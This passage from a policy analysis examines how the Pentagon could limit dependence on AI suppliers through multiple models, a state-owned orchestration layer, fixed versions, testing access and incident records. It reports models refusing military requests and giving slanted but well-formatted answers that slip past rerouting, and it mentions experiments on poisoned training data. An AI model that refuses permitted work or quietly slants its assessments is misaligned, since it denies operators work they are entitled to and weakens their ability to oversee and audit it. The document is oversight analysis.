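An officer must be able to see which model, data and rules produced the advice, and to reject it without stopping the rest of the process. Wei and Shu also propose a test for buyers, which is whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. Removing Claude took 220 days, which suggests that the Pentagon would have done badly on this test in February.

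The design deals well with open refusals, because the orchestration layer can send the request to another model. If a staff makes 200 requests and the main model refuses 5 percent, ten go to the second model. If that model refuses half of them, a person still has to handle five. Slanted answers are harder to catch, because a confident assessment in the correct format doesn't trigger rerouting.

The common format can also keep information from the commander. Suppose it has fields only for the type of target, the location and the confidence level. A model's output might mention children's paintings on a wall, but that detail would be lost because the format has no field for it. A common format makes it easier to change models, but whoever designs it decides what information from any model can reach the commander.

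Nobody has published a test of this design. It might have helped in the Minab case, but only if the state had written a rule that sent targets with old images to a reviewer.

The Pentagon also buys much of its orchestration from Palantir. Hegseth's January order directs program managers to demand interfaces and documentation good enough for another company to connect its products without the main contractor's help. If managers enforce this, replacing a model inside Maven should become easier, but the state still wouldn't own the layer that connects everything.

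### Fixed versions and the right to go back

A staff can protect itself against version drift by staying on a fixed version and keeping the right to return to an older one. But Hegseth's order requires the AI office to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. He wrote that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning that a model's behaviour does not fully match what people want from it.

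Replacing models quickly has advantages, since an old model may be less capable and easier for an enemy to attack. But if four suppliers each released a new model every two months, the Pentagon would have to test 24 models a year, or about one every 15 days. Officers would also have little time to learn one version's typical mistakes before the next arrived.

A safer practice would be to install the new version quickly but keep the old one running beside it. Staff could use the new model for low-risk work, compare the two on realistic cases and move targeting work to the new one only once they understood the differences. This would meet the 30-day goal for deployment without moving all work to the new model at once. It would cost more, because the military would need the computing power and trained people to run both.

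The right to freeze a model version protects the military more when it holds its own copy. If the model runs in the supplier's cloud, the military relies on the supplier to keep the old version available, and the supplier could still change the classifiers around it. A request that worked on Monday might then fail on Tuesday even though the model was the same. A contract should therefore cover the model, its instructions and its classifiers.

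### Testing and records

The June memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work. It also calls for a test range for these systems. These plans could reduce the military's dependence on suppliers' claims, but their value depends on access to the systems and on staff. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, questions whether the Pentagon can get enough data from proprietary systems to monitor them. It also reports that the Pentagon has sharply reduced its efforts to test major weapons systems and assess civilian harm.

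The Government Accountability Office's October review points to a similar problem, that the government may have too few staff to make use of a right to test AI systems. Officials on six of the ten projects it surveyed had identified risks in using their systems in operations, according to KJZZ. The office recommended dealing with the staff shortage in the division that teaches responsible AI, but reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the vacancies.

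Investigators need records as well as tests. *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, published by MeriTalk, describes a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September and offers a useful precedent. Teams that write software with AI must record the models, versions and important data sets they used, and approved AI services must let designated officials audit them. Because the instruction covers software development, an engineer who uses a model to write part of a targeting program must record the model's version, but the instruction does not require this of an analyst who uses a model to assess a target.

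A similar rule for decision aids could require staffs to keep the model's version, its instructions, the data it received, its answer, any refusal and the name of the person who approved the result. Investigators could then rerun the case after a mistake. The June memorandum defines "AI incident response" but does not use the term in its unclassified instructions. It also ordered a classified annex, which may cover the subject.

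Detailed records could also lead commanders to accept doubtful recommendations to protect themselves, because they know investigators can easily find every recommendation they reject. The rule would work better if reviewers studied accepted recommendations as closely as rejected ones.

### Legislation and allied buyers

Congress could make some of these protections permanent, but its recent work on defence purchasing has been mixed. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, at the US National Defense University, reports that the House and Senate committee versions of the defence bill for fiscal year 2026 both called for AI governance frameworks and teams to manage, oversee and assess models. While Congress was considering the bill, Gledhill warned in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* that it would reduce the data that suppliers must disclose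 and the testing that shows whether their products work. Those cuts would leave the teams overseeing models with less information to examine.

OpenAI supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. In its principles, OpenAI acknowledges that nobody elected it and argues that giving powerful AI to any government risks concentrating power. As of late November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking which uses OpenAI wanted Congress to regulate. A clear law on surveillance or autonomous weapons would apply to every supplier and make the meaning of "any lawful use" clearer. It could also make companies' own bans on the same uses largely unnecessary.

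Smaller states cannot set terms for suppliers as easily as the United States can. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that any government can still use its purchases to turn legal aims into technical requirements before a supplier finishes the design. A buyer worried about civilian harm could refuse to pay for an interface that shows one casualty figure without a range. If several allies made the same demand, a supplier would have more reason to include a range in its standard product.

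NATO, which bought its own version of Maven, offers a framework for this kind of cooperation. According to Wei and Shu, NATO's revised AI strategy emphasises testing, responsible use and systems that work together. They suggest that allies agree on common formats for recording the origin of data, limits on use, logs and human approval, while each country chooses its own models. An allied officer who received a target file in such a format could see the date of the images behind it and which model had assessed them. The date alone might have prompted an officer to check a target like the school in Minab.

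Britain has concentrated on testing. OpenAI describes a growing partnership with the British government on cyber security, testing and evaluation, and the UK AI Security Institute helped run the experiments on poisoned training data. A government with this expertise can examine a product before its armed forces depend on it, even if it could never build a competing one. But if the product tests badly, the government's main option is to refuse it, unless a contract gives it further rights.

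The table compares the remedies with the five routes.

| Remedy | Policy injection | Version drift | Withdrawal leverage | Audit asymmetry | Normative drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" clause | Removes contractual bans but not trained refusals | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| June ban on supplier interference | Limits new restrictions after delivery | Requires approval of material changes | Forbids a cut-off, but fully secure only if the military runs its own copy | Little effect | No effect |
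| Neutrality rules | Replace some of the supplier's values with the government's | Little effect | No effect | Provide documents but not the model's internal settings | No effect |
| Several suppliers | Another model may accept a refused request | Add versions to test | Greatly weaken it | No effect | Loosen habits tied to one product, but not reliance on AI |
| State-owned control layer | Reroutes open refusals but misses slanted answers | Allows a quick return to an older version | Makes replacement easier | Keeps the military's own logs | Helps if officers use its review points |
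| Fixed versions and rollback | Keep whatever limits the old version had | Close it if instructions and filters are fixed too | Help only if the military holds a copy | Let investigators rerun a case | No effect |
| Access for testing | Finds common refusals but may miss rare ones | Reveals differences between versions | No effect | Narrows it, especially with access to internal settings | Little effect |
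| Incident records | Reveal refusals afterwards | Link a mistake to a version | No effect | Narrow it | Can show how often officers depart from the advice |
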